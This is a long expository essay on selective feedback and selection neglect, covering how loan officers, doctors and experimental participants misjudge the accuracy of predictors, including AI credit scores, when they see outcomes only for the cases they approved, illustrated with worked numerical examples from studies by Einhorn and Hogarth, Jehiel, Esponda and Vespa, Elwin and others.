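Suppose 70% of customers tip well after good service and 30% after poor service. The waiter guesses at random which customers will be generous, and gives those customers good service and the others poor service. Of the customers he expected to be generous, 70% tip well, against 30% of the others. Most people would find this record convincing, and no outcomes are missing from it, since the waiter sees every tip. His guesses even pass the test that showed the credit score was worthless, because the customers he rated higher did tip better.

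The waiter could test his skill at predicting tips by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. If his predictions are worthless, tips will depend on the service. But if he is right about his customers, the experiment costs him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this would always choose to run the experiment. A bank faces a similar choice when it considers lending to people with low scores. A manager who gives the most promising recruits the best training, or a lender who offers high scorers a lower interest rate, may be in the waiter's position without realising it.

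Recent medical research deals with the same effect in prediction models. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will live for six months and treats only the patients with the best prospects. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so those patients lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients it helps. The example has no figures, but the numbers might look like this, with 100 patients of each kind:

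| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone gets treatment | Survivors when only slow-growing tumours get treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Twenty more patients die, yet the model looks better at telling survivors from those who die. The chance that it ranks a survivor above a non-survivor, counting ties as half, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. In simulations, van Amsterdam and his colleagues found that harmful policies could raise this measure by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme.

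A calibration curve would show the change in this example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model was calibrated before the hospital used it, it stays calibrated afterwards only if the treatment decisions don't change or the changes have no effect on outcomes. The proof covers a simple setting with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that had previously treated either everyone or no one. But it means perfect calibration before and after adoption is no evidence that the model has helped anyone.

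The warning disappears if the hospital retrains the model on the new outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts that such a patient has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its heart-lung support machines for patients with at least a 10% chance. These patients therefore go without a machine and die. The retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival, which matches the records. The machines may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital has no recent patients of this kind who received one.

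*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. That might work where some doctors ignored the model, but when every doctor follows the same rule, few uninfluenced outcomes remain. A prediction can block learning even when it did not change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points to cases in which the decision changed only how the predicted outcome came about, as when doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway.

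These medical examples are hypothetical or simulated, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. But real policies of this kind exist. Van Amsterdam and his colleagues mention the scores doctors use in small-cell lung cancer, meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

### Whether the AI or the user gets the credit

Einhorn and Hogarth wrote about people's confidence in their own judgement. A loan officer who uses an AI has to evaluate the AI's judgement as well as their own, and a repaid loan doesn't show which one was responsible. If the officer lends only to people whom both favour, a high hit rate could come from the AI, the officer or the base rate. The AI can look reliable because of the officer's phone calls, as in the earlier example, or an officer who adds nothing can look skilled because of the AI.

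Disagreements should help to separate the two, but the officer sees results only for those that end in a loan. Applicants rejected by the AI with a correlation of 0.3 would repay 77% of the time. If an officer gave loans to 100 of them chosen at random, 77 would repay. The AI would seem to have been wrong about those 77 and the officer right, though the officer had shown no skill. To judge the AI, the officer would have to compare that 77% with the 90% repayment rate among the applicants the AI preferred.

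The same lending policy can therefore lead one officer to trust the AI too much and another to trust it too little. The theory predicts unjustified confidence, but not whether people will place it in the AI or in themselves.

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, found that people placed false confidence in themselves. Participants imagined being lawyers who had to guess whether potential jurors would allow a terminally ill patient to end their own life. The jurors were real survey respondents, and participants saw five facts about each, such as age and church attendance. Some participants could also click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction and the probability that it was correct. The researchers told them that the equation was right 77% of the time on the people used to build it. On new people, it was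 right 74% of the time.

In the first experiment, participants judged 120 jurors, then another 60 as a test. Those with access to the equation looked at its prediction for well under half of the test jurors. They were right 65% of the time, slightly more often than people without access (61% or 62%), but less often than if they had always copied the equation. Afterwards, they estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Participants who had learned each juror's real answer during the first 120 cases said 49% and the others said 61%, but the true figure was about 25% in both groups.

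Learning the answers did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in each prediction. In a second experiment, showing people a graph of their confidence and accuracy also failed. A third experiment succeeded by making participants answer questions from memory about how confident and how accurate they had been, and how far they should adjust. These participants looked at the equation for 68% of the test jurors, compared with 48% in the control group. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 68%, and their overconfidence fell from 10 percentage points to 6.

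This supports the claim that people can see many outcomes and remain overconfident. But it also weakens the case against selective feedback. The participants who got feedback learned the answer for every juror, so missing outcomes can't explain why they stayed overconfident. The aid was a simple equation, and people may treat a modern AI differently.

### What people believe about the cases they rejected

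Einhorn and Hogarth argue mainly from the structure of the task. They show that a hit rate can be high when validity is low, but people who see a high hit rate will not necessarily conclude that validity is high, because that depends on what they assume about the rejected cases.

In the earlier example of the worthless score, 160 of 200 loans were repaid. Three officers could see these same outcomes and judge the AI differently. One assumes that the rejected applicants would also have repaid 80% of the time, and correctly concludes that the AI can't tell good applicants from bad. Another assumes that nearly all of them would have defaulted, and concludes that the AI is superb. A third never thinks about them and treats 80% as a measure of how good the AI is. Einhorn and Hogarth's remarks about attention and memory fit the third officer best, but don't explain much about what people assume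 when they do think about missing outcomes.

A good reply to part of this objection is that selective feedback might only preserve confidence people already had, rather than create false confidence. This explanation assumes much less about people's psychology. Someone who already trusts a score can keep trusting it without any theory about the rejected applicants, because they never learn anything about those applicants that could challenge their trust.

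People seem to be overconfident before they get any feedback. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) ran eight experiments on difficult judgements, and about 80% of participants in each were overconfident. In one, participants used charts of share prices to predict whether each share would rise or fall over the next month. Those who had studied sample charts without learning the outcomes were right 44% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. Those who had also learned the outcomes did much the same, with 49% right and 64% confidence.

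Outcomes were more useful in a task that people could learn. In another of the experiments, participants tried to tell American handwriting from European. Those who had studied ten correctly labelled samples, five of each kind, were right 77% of the time and 75% confident. Those who had studied the same samples without labels were right 53% of the time and 65% confident. A loan officer's records are more like the labelled set with many of the labels removed.

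Neither Fischhoff and Slovic nor Sieck and Arkes hid the outcomes of rejected cases, so their experiments can't show how much selective feedback adds to ordinary overconfidence. Measuring that requires comparing people who see every outcome with people who see outcomes only for the cases they choose, and asking both groups about the cases they rejected. Later experimenters have done this, but they disagree about how people deal with the missing outcomes.

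## The view that people treat the observed cases as a fair sample

Several economists have concluded that people mostly ignore missing outcomes and treat the cases they can see as typical of all cases, an error known as selection neglect. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, describe an early example from research on mutual funds. Fund companies advertise only their best-performing funds, and both novices and professionals failed to allow for this when they judged the advertisements.

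Einhorn and Hogarth wrote about people who judge cases and then see their own successes. Selection neglect can also affect someone who only reads other people's results.

### Learning from businesses that other people opened

Jehiel (2018), in *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias*, modeled what happens when many investors make this mistake at once. Each investor forms an impression of one project without knowing how impressions relate to profits. The investor therefore looks up past projects that give the same impression, averages their profits, and invests if the average exceeds the cost. But only funded projects have profits to look up, and the investors don't allow for that.

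Jehiel illustrates this with people deciding whether to open a business (the numbers are not Jehiel's). Suppose there are 400 possible businesses, and each costs 60 to open. Half are lucrative and earn 100, and the other half are poor and earn nothing. A lucrative business has an equal chance of looking good or medium to anyone who examines it, and a poor one has an equal chance of looking medium or bad. People notice different things, so a business that looks good to one person may look medium to another. Half of all medium-looking businesses are lucrative, so they earn 50 on average and aren't worth opening.

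Now suppose that people open every business that looks good or medium to them. All 200 lucrative businesses open, and so do 100 of the poor ones. A newcomer examines these 300 and sorts them by their own impression:

| Newcomer's impression | Lucrative | Poor | Share lucrative among opened businesses | Share lucrative among all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | 100 | 50 | 67% | 50% |
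| Bad | 0 | 50 | 0% | 0% |

In these records, medium-looking businesses earned 67 on average, so the newcomer opens one. Other newcomers do the same, so the next generation inherits the same kind of record, and more years of data don't correct the mistake.

The records mislead because the founders had already screened out half of the poor businesses, using impressions that the newcomer can't see. The loan officer's phone calls distorted the AI's calibration curve in the same way. If everyone formed the same impression of each business, the founders would have no information that the newcomer lacked, and the bias would disappear. Jehiel also assumes that better impressions go with better returns. In an example Jehiel constructs without this assumption, investors fund too few projects.

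The newcomer is wrong only about medium-looking businesses. In a version of the model where impressions vary continuously, Jehiel likewise finds that investors are most overoptimistic about middling projects. Very strong or very weak impressions leave so little doubt that selection hardly matters.

### How skilled predecessors make the record more misleading

If the earlier founders had known the true odds, they would have opened only the 100 businesses that looked good to them, and all of these would have made money. About 50 of them would look medium to the newcomer, who would conclude that a medium-looking business always succeeds, when the true chance is still 50%.

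Jehiel proves that, in his model generally, when more investors decide correctly, the others over-invest more. Over-investment limits itself because the resulting failures enter the records. If a business cost 80 to open instead of 60, medium-looking businesses would seem worth opening to newcomers who saw the records when nobody opened them, but not when everybody did. The market would settle at people opening a third of them, at which point average earnings in the records would be exactly 80.

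### An investment game with dice

Barron, Huck and Jehiel tested these predictions in a Berlin laboratory with 192 people. A project succeeded if three ten-sided dice totalled at least 22, and each player saw one die before deciding whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so investing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 29%. That is true only when the visible die shows 9 or 10, so a player who calculated correctly would invest 20% of the time.

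The researchers explained the dice to everyone and checked their understanding with seven questions. Players also saw a chart of past projects from the other two members of their group. For each value of the player's own die, it gave the number of past projects and the share that had succeeded. Such a chart can greatly overstate the chance of success. When the player's own die shows 6, the true chance is 15%. But if the other players invest only when their own dice show 6 or more, 30% of the funded projects with a 6 succeed, just enough to make investing look worthwhile.

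The 192 players were split into four conditions of 48, which differed in what the chart contained. The table compares what players did in the last five of the 20 rounds with the model's predictions for players who take the chart at face value.

| Past projects in the chart | Predicted share of die values at which players invest | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| All projects, funded or not | 20% | 28% |
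| Funded projects, chosen by players who saw the same die | 20% | 29% |
| Funded projects, chosen by players who saw different dice | 50% | 36% |
| As above, but a robot that knew all three dice replaced one player | 58% | 42% |

The results follow the predicted order. Seeing only funded projects raised investment by 8 percentage points, and adding the all-knowing robot raised it by another 6. When players saw the same die, selection had almost no effect, as the model predicts. But the 8-point rise is only about a quarter of what the model predicts for fully naive players. Even players who saw every outcome invested too often, so selection neglect can't explain all of the over-investment.

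A second experiment, run online with 1,000 people, measured individual naivety more directly. Participants made the dice decision once, using records of projects that earlier participants had funded. They also made the same choices in two lotteries with stated probabilities. One lottery used the correct probabilities for the dice game, and the other used those a person would infer from taking the records at face value. Comparing a person's choices across the three tasks shows which probabilities they seemed to be using in the dice decision, whatever their taste for risk.

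Of the 202 people in the main version, 47% invested exactly as often as in the face-value lottery, and another 25% invested even more. Another 8% fell between the two lotteries, which suggests a partial correction, and only 3% matched the correct lottery. These figures may overstate selection neglect, because people who saw no past records also over-invested, and some may have been bad at calculating dice odds. The researchers therefore ran another version in which a total of 17 was enough for success. There, people without records came closer to the correct choices, but 79% of those with records were still at least partly naive, and 6% matched the correct lottery.

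### A hundred rounds of voting

Players in the dice game learned from other people's choices, but Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, studied people whose own choices also helped determine what they saw. In each of 100 rounds, a participant and two computers voted for either a risky project or a safe one, and the majority decided. The risky project paid 5 if it was good and 1 if it was bad. The safe project paid between 1.25 and 4.75, and the participant knew the amount before voting. Participants found out whether the risky project was good only when the majority chose it.

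The risky project was good a quarter of the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. For 68 participants, the computers voted at random. For the other 66, the computers always voted for the risky project when it was good, and a third of the time when it was bad. These 66 should never have voted for the risky project. Both computers voted for it whenever it was good, so a participant's vote could change the result only when it was bad.

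The record depended on how the participant voted. Someone who never voted for the risky project would see it succeed 75% of the time, because it went ahead only when both computers backed it. Always voting for it would lower that figure to 37.5%, because more bad projects would get through. Both figures are above the true rate of 25%, so the more cautious voter would see the more misleading record.

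Participants with the informed computers saw the risky project succeed 56% of the time on average. Asked afterwards how often it was good, they said 48%, when it was good in 26% of their rounds. They also estimated that it was good in 45% of the rounds their own vote had decided. It was good in none of them, and they could have learned this by looking back at those rounds.

Experience did not correct the mistake. The two groups behaved similarly at round 25 but differed more after that. By the last ten rounds, about four in five participants had settled on a fixed rule, voting for the risky project whenever the safe one paid less than some cutoff. The cutoff averaged about 1.9 for those with random computers and about 2.3 for those with informed computers. Only 3 of the 66 participants explained the best choice correctly, and there was essentially no sign in the votes that others had found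 it.

However, participants weren't fully naive. Taking the record at face value would have produced a gap of about one point between the groups, but the actual gap was 0.4. Esponda and Vespa estimate that the typical participant gave rounds decided by their own vote between four and five times as much weight as other rounds. This extra weight moved people in the right direction, but such rounds made up only a third of the total. The mistake also cost little money, since a fully naive participant who didn't mind risk would have earned about 94% of the best possible amount. People might think harder with more money at stake, although the group with random computers did fairly well under similar incentives.

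*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports an earlier voting experiment in which between 50% and 80% of participants voted badly, depending on the feedback they received. The mistakes persisted despite experience and hints.

### A dashboard of approved loans

Suppose a bank's AI gives each of 400 applicants a 60% chance of repaying. Exactly 240 of them would repay, so the score is correct. The bank makes money only if at least 75% of borrowers repay. Experienced loan officers interviewed these applicants and lent to the 100 who impressed them most, and 85 repaid. A new officer then sees on a dashboard of past loans, sorted by score, that 85% of borrowers with a 60% score repaid.

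If the new officer treats those borrowers as typical, the AI appears underconfident by 25 points, and everyone with a 60% score looks like a good customer. The officer lends to the next 400 such applicants, and 160 default. If the interviewers had been more skilful, 95 of the 100 earlier borrowers might have repaid, and the dashboard would have been even more misleading.

The new officer would also undervalue the interviews, because 85% would seem to be the normal repayment rate at that score. Esponda and Vespa's participants similarly thought the computers rejected 36% of good projects, when the computers never rejected any. People can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same high repayment rate, crediting it to good judgement if they have an illusion of validity and to the applicants if they neglect selection.

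The dashboard example is an inference from the experiments, in which nobody used an AI's confidence score or decided on real loans. The dice players' chart was close to a calibration curve, since it showed the success rate of past projects at each value of a signal. But a new loan officer can ask colleagues why they turned applicants down, which the dice players could not do.

### Whether people adjust when they can see the selection

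One objection is that people neglect selection only when it is hidden, and that many would adjust if someone pointed it out. Jehiel himself notes that earlier experiments found selection neglect when the bias wasn't obvious or was hard to correct for. Esponda and Vespa's earlier experiment also gives the objection some support, because participants had trouble working out what they could infer from a hypothetical event, but not from one that had already happened.

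Barron and his colleagues found that explaining how the outcomes arose helped somewhat. In extra sessions of the dice game, players who were not told how the dice determined success invested even more than players who knew the rules. Making the problem easier also clearly helped, but most of the error remained. On a scale where 0 means taking the records at face value and 1 means choosing correctly, online participants averaged −0.09 with three dice and 0.27 with two.

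Drawing attention to the selection did not reduce naivety. The researchers asked some online participants leading questions meant to make them think about the problem differently. They gave others a second table showing how many projects earlier investors had funded, which made it plain that some were missing. Players in the laboratory knew that the robot funded every successful project and no unsuccessful ones, which made the selection about as obvious as it could be, yet they over-invested the most.

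Noticing that cases are missing doesn't tell people how far to adjust. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (Zhao, 2026) models perfectly rational people who learn from a record that shows some kinds of decision more often than others. If they know exactly how likely each kind is to appear, they can give less weight to the overrepresented kinds and eventually learn the truth. But if they are even slightly wrong about those probabilities, they may never learn it.

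The new loan officer faces a harder problem because the missing data are outcomes. Suppose the dashboard also showed that the bank had rejected 300 of the 400 applicants with a 60% score. The officer would know that the 85% repayment rate came from a selected group, but the rate for all 400 could still be anywhere from 21% to 96%. To narrow that range, the officer would need to know how good the earlier interviewers were at spotting people who would default.

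## The view that people fill in the missing outcomes

Some psychologists think that a person who never learns how a case turned out stores the outcome they expected and later treats it as experience. This hypothesis is called constructivist coding. A loan officer who turns down an applicant, for example, has usually read the file and formed an expectation, which the officer would then count as an outcome when judging applicants in general. Someone who neglects selection would ignore that applicant instead. If the hypothesis is right, selective feedback makes people too pessimistic about the cases they reject, though it may do little harm to their decisions.

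### One rejected applicant

Suppose a loan officer reads an application, expects a default and refuses the loan. An officer who remembers only observed outcomes adds nothing to memory, while one who fills in missing outcomes adds the expected default.

One such case hardly matters, but lenders refuse many people. The officer with 1,000 applicants approved 400 and saw 340 of them repay. Of the 600 rejected applicants, 300 would also have repaid. What the officer comes to believe about the base rate depends on what happens to those 600 in memory:

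| Treatment of rejected applicants | Remembered repayments | Remembered cases | Remembered base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 340 | 400 | 85% |
| Each stored as a default | 340 | 1,000 | 34% |
| True outcomes, if known | 640 | 1,000 | 64% |

The two officers are wrong in opposite directions. The lowest base rate consistent with the records is 34%, which would be the rate if every unseen outcome was bad.

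If *h* is the hit rate, *s* is the selection ratio and *m* is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid, the true base rate is *hs* + *m*(1 − *s*). The officer who ignores the rejected applicants estimates it as *h*, which is too high by (*h* − *m*)(1 − *s*). The officer who stores them as defaults estimates it as *hs*, which is too low by *m*(1 − *s*). Storing them as defaults is therefore more accurate whenever *m* is less than half of *h*. In the example, *m* is 50% and half of *h* is 42.5%, so the officer who ignores the rejected applicants is slightly closer.

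In other kinds of work, filling in the missing outcomes works better. If doctors biopsy only men with suspicious scans, probably few of the other men have significant cancer, so counting them all as healthy causes only a small error. The researchers in the British prostate study counted them this way on purpose.

Filling in missing outcomes also gives the officer examples of default to compare new applicants with. An officer who remembers only approved borrowers remembers mostly people who repaid, so almost any new applicant will resemble a good borrower. The filled-in defaults are concentrated among the applicants who looked worst. If those applicants really are worse risks, the officer can still have an accurate idea of what kind of person defaults, even if the remembered default rate is wrong.

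### Choosing profitable companies

Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007), in *Constructivist Coding*, tested how people learn from selective feedback. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) describes and simulates the task in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*. Working on a computer, 64 participants used four features, such as the number of staff, to predict how companies would perform. Each feature had a value from 0 to 10, and the outcome depended on a weighted sum of the features, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Half of the companies were profitable, and participants had to select the ones they expected to make a profit.

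Half of the participants trained on 120 companies and learned the outcome for every one. The other half trained on 240 companies but learned the outcome only for those they selected. Everyone then judged 60 more companies without feedback.

The test phase can separate the two kinds of memory because they lead to opposite mistakes. Someone who remembered only the companies they had selected would remember mostly profitable ones and tend to select too many new companies. Someone who had stored every rejected company as a failure would select too few.

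Participants who had seen every outcome selected 52% of the test companies, close to the true base rate of 50%. Those who had trained with selective feedback selected 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 41%). A model that stored every rejected company as unprofitable predicted 48% for the first group and 34% for the second.

These participants erred in the opposite direction from the dice players, who invested too often. This may be because Elwin's participants examined every company they rejected, so they had an expectation about each one to remember, whereas the dice players saw only a chart of projects that other people had funded. If so, a loan officer who rejects applicants would judge them too harshly, while a new colleague who reads a dashboard of approved loans would judge them too favorably.

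### Why the decisions hardly suffered

Elwin and colleagues reported that selective feedback did not impair performance. A calculation shows how this can be true even though people selected a third of the companies when half were profitable.

Suppose a person forms an impression of each company, expressed as a number. Impressions of profitable and unprofitable companies follow two overlapping bell curves, and the average for profitable companies is one standard deviation higher. The person selects every company whose impression exceeds some cut-off. Out of 1,000 companies, half of them profitable, two different cut-offs give these results:

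| Share selected | Profitable companies selected | Unprofitable companies selected | Hit rate | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 346 | 154 | 69% | 69% |
| 33% | 250 | 79 | 76% | 67% |

The stricter person misses an additional 96 profitable companies but avoids an additional 75 unprofitable ones, so the share of correct decisions drops by only two points. The hit rate, which is all the person can see, rises by seven points.

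The loss in accuracy grows as people get better at the task. If the two averages are two standard deviations apart, the same change in selection lowers accuracy from 84% to 79%. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, so a bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan might prefer the stricter cut-off.

Participants with selective feedback also trained on twice as many companies. If they selected half of them, they saw as many outcomes as the other group. The result is good evidence that people can learn to decide well from selective feedback, but not that they learn as quickly per case.

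### A stored default or a blank

Something other than filling in missing outcomes could also make people too choosy. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a person who learns a cut-off by correcting mistakes. Whenever the simulated person discovers a wrong decision, the cut-off moves part of the way towards that case's value. With full feedback, selecting a bad case raises the cut-off and rejecting a good case lowers it. When half of all cases were good, the simulated person found the best cut-off without knowing any statistics.

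With selective feedback, the result depends on *p*, the share of rejected cases that the person counts as good. If *p* is 0, the person thinks every rejection was right. Then only bad selections move the cut-off, and they always move it up.

But someone who stored nothing about rejected cases would behave the same way as someone who stored them as failures. They would never discover a wrongly rejected company, so nothing would lower their cut-off either. A selection rate of 33% is therefore evidence that people don't take the observed cases as typical, but it is consistent with both storing rejected cases as failures and storing nothing about them.

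The results also don't require people to store every rejected company as a failure. Ghaffarzadegan ran 2,000 simulations at each of two learning speeds, varying *p* and how well the person could tell good cases from bad, and found many combinations that ended with a selection rate between 30% and 36%. These included a fairly skilled judge who was certain of every rejection, as well as less skilled judges who were less certain. In all the matching runs, the person underestimated how many good cases they had rejected.

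In the company calculation, 154 of the 500 companies rejected at the 50% selection rate were profitable, or 31%. Someone who counted 31% of their rejections as missed opportunities would remember the correct base rate. Filling in the missing outcomes leads to errors when people treat a probable failure as a certain one.

### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Asking people what they believe about the whole group is one way to tell whether they remember an unseen outcome as a failure or leave it blank. Elwin did this in two recruitment experiments, reported in *Living and Learning* (2012). Participants chose among job applicants and got no feedback about those they rejected. When they hired fewer, they came to believe that a smaller proportion of applicants were suitable.

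Recruiters' lower estimates of the base rate are better evidence that they fill in the missing outcomes than their selection rates are. A choosier recruiter usually has a higher hit rate, so a recruiter who ignored the rejected applicants should have come to think more highly of applicants in general. A recruiter who only adjusted a cut-off after each bad hire would have had no particular reason to lower their estimate of the base rate.

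It leaves open when people fill in the missing outcomes. Participants may have stored each rejected applicant as unsuitable at the time, as the hypothesis holds. Or they may have waited until someone asked, then reasoned that about a third of applicants must have been suitable because they had hired about a third. Researchers could check by showing participants some of the rejected applicants again and asking whether they had ever learned the outcome. If participants confidently recalled outcomes that nobody had given them, that would support the hypothesis. If they knew they had never been told, the belief would look more like a later inference.

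Elwin was mainly interested in beliefs that people held before they started. When participants aimed for high performance, they hired few applicants and kept their incorrect beliefs. When the task emphasised learning, they hired more, saw a more representative group and corrected their beliefs. Elwin suggests that people respond to the experiences they have but can't adjust for how those experiences were selected, even when they did the selecting.

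For example, suppose that half of 1,000 applicants would repay (the figures are not Elwin's). One officer believes that only 20% would and approves 200, while another believes that 80% would and approves 800. Both are as skilled as the person in the company calculation and store every rejected applicant as a default.

| Initial belief about the base rate | Approved | Repaid | Remembered base rate | True base rate |
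|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 163 | 16% | 50% |
| 80% | 800 | 463 | 46% | 50% |

The pessimist's experience seems to slightly more than confirm the pessimist's belief. Experience almost completely corrects the optimist's belief, because 337 of the approved applicants default and the optimist has to fill in only 200 outcomes. An officer whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults this year has the same reason to be selective as Elwin's performance group had.

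A pessimist would also be slow to notice an improvement. In the example, 337 of the pessimist's 800 rejected applicants, or 42%, would have repaid. If the economy improved and that share rose to 60%, the officer would still store 800 defaults. The hit rate among approved applicants might rise too, but the officer could easily attribute that to good judgement. A worsening economy would be easier to spot, because approved borrowers would start to default. The company experiment can't show how people cope with such changes, because its companies followed one fixed rule.

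### Different base rates

Half of the companies in the 2007 experiment were profitable. Real base rates are often much higher or lower, and the evidence that people fill in the missing outcomes is weaker in those cases.

Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, set the base rate at 20%, 50% or 80%. Some participants learned the outcome of every case, and others learned it only when they made a positive decision, such as hiring an applicant. At base rates of 50% and 80%, participants with selective feedback made systematically fewer positive decisions than those with full feedback, as constructivist coding predicts. At 20%, the two groups ended with about the same selection rate, but the selective-feedback group took longer to reach it.

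People with full feedback made the best decisions, but after 300 learning trials their advantage was small. At the two higher base rates, a group given partial feedback did nearly as well as people who saw every outcome. This suggests that the shortage of positive decisions came from which outcomes were missing, not simply how many. Stewart and his colleagues concluded that their results partly supported constructivist coding. Their simulations pointed to overconfidence about cases without feedback, similar to Ghaffarzadegan's finding.

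In *Detection and Selection Decisions with Conditional Feedback*, the same researchers (Holzworth, Stewart and Mumpower, 2018) used a passenger-screening task in which as few as 10% of passengers carried something worth finding. At moderate and high base rates, participants under selective feedback, who learned only about the passengers they searched, again made fewer searches than participants who learned about everyone, but at the 10% base rate they made more. The researchers describe the extra searching as a more exploratory strategy, and they doubt that one explanation covers all of their base rates.

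Strict filling in can't produce that result, because someone who was sure that every unsearched passenger was harmless would have no reason to explore. A person who searches almost nobody gets almost no feedback, and may notice this more readily than a loan officer who sees hundreds of repayments a year. If so, people fill in missing outcomes when they get enough feedback to satisfy them, and look for outcomes when they get very little. This is easy to test, since an experimenter can change how much feedback people get without changing the base rate.

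Ghaffarzadegan and Stewart raised two further objections in 2011, which Ghaffarzadegan summarised in a newsletter posted by the Brunswik Society (2022), a group of researchers who study judgement. They addressed the model that Elwin, Henriksson and their colleagues had developed by 2010. One objection is that the model implies a selection rate that never stops falling. Suppose an officer stores all rejected applicants as defaults and each year approves the share of applicants who seemed good the year before. With 1,000 applicants a year, half of them good, and the same skill as in the earlier examples, this happens:

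| Year | Approved | Repaid | Hit rate | Good applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 346 | 69% | 154 |
| 2 | 346 | 260 | 75% | 240 |
| 3 | 260 | 205 | 79% | 295 |
| 4 | 205 | 167 | 81% | 333 |

The officer's record improves every year while the bank turns away more and more good customers. Real lenders don't keep cutting back until they make no loans, and if people in experiments had done so, selective feedback would have hurt their performance far more than it did. Something must stop the decline, perhaps doubt about some rejections, occasional trial loans or a fixed lending budget.

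The other objection is that the model overstates the bias when the base rate is high. If an officer rejected 500 applicants at random, storing them all as defaults would be wrong in 100 cases if 20% of the group would repay, and in 400 if 80% would. Stewart and his colleagues found that people do become too choosy at high base rates, but the model predicts a larger effect. Perhaps someone who sees nearly every approved applicant repay finds it hard to believe that every rejected one would have defaulted. Ghaffarzadegan and Stewart proposed extending the model to deal with both problems.

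### What filled-in outcomes would do to an AI's record

None of these experiments used an AI's confidence score. Participants formed their own expectations from several cues, so we can only infer how filling in missing outcomes would affect trust in an AI.

If an officer follows the AI's recommendations and remembers every rejected applicant as someone who defaulted, the AI will seem much more accurate than it is. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the AI approved 340 good borrowers and rejected 300 applicants who would have defaulted, so it was right in 64% of cases. The officer would remember 340 repayments and 600 correct rejections, an accuracy of 94%. An officer who ignored the rejected applicants would remember an accuracy of 85%.

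Filling in inflates the apparent reliability of a worthless score even more. In the earlier example, approved and rejected applicants were equally good risks, but an officer who filled in the missing outcomes would remember 80% of the approved applicants as having repaid and all of the rejected ones as people who would have defaulted. This could explain how an officer comes to think a worthless AI is superb. Filling in keeps decisions cautious, but it would also keep the officer from doubting the AI's low scores.

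An officer who judged the AI by its calibration could draw a harsher conclusion from the same memories. Applicants with a 70% score fell below the cut-off, and the officer would remember none of them repaying, so a perfectly calibrated score would look 70 percentage points too high. Which of these errors people made would depend on whether they judged an AI by its recommendations or by its percentages.

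Filling in missing outcomes has a different effect when the officer overrules the AI. The officer who phoned employers rejected 50 of the 200 applicants with a 90% score and saw 135 of the other 150 repay, so the AI looked perfectly calibrated. If the officer stored the 50 rejected applicants as defaults, he or she would remember a repayment rate of 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. That is close to the true rate of 70%, so the officer would rightly conclude that the AI was overconfident.

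That works because the phone calls were informative and only 5 of the 50 rejected applicants would have repaid. An officer with only unfounded hunches might reject 50 at random, of whom 35 would have repaid. The approved applicants would then repay at the true rate of 70%, but the officer would remember 52.5% and think the AI much worse than it was. In both cases, the officer fills in the missing outcomes as if the rejections had been correct.

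An experiment with an AI could separate these possibilities by hiding the outcomes of rejected cases and asking participants how often cases at each score would have turned out well. If their answers for rejected cases matched the hit rate among approved cases, that would suggest selection neglect, while answers near zero would suggest constructivist coding in its strict form. Participants might also repeat the AI's scores, saying that about 30% of applicants with a 30% score would have repaid. They would then have filled in the missing outcomes with the AI's predictions, so its scores would seem calibrated even where nobody had checked them.

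## The view that doubt about a good machine may never be resolved

Selective feedback can also make people distrust a reliable AI. After an unlucky start, a loan officer may ignore the AI's advice and so never make the loans that would have shown the advice was good. Even a doctor who keeps consulting a good machine and learns from every biopsy may never stop doubting it.

### The hot stove effect

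Denrell and March (2001) described the first problem in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and called it the hot stove effect. The name recalls Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on one, hot or cold. People tend to repeat what worked and drop what didn't, so they discover that they have overrated an option when they choose it again, but they avoid an option they underrate and get no evidence that would correct them.

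Suppose 1,000 loan officers try an AI whose recommended applicants repay 80% of the time. Each officer makes five loans on its advice. Those who see at least four repaid make another 95, and the others stop using the AI.

| First five loans | Officers | Average hit rate after five loans | Average hit rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five repaid | 737 | 89% | 80% |
| Three or fewer repaid | 263 | 55% | 55% |

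The lucky officers overrated the AI at first, but they corrected their estimates as they made more loans. The unlucky officers still think it is right 55% of the time. The average estimate across all 1,000 officers is 74%, even though none of them miscounted.

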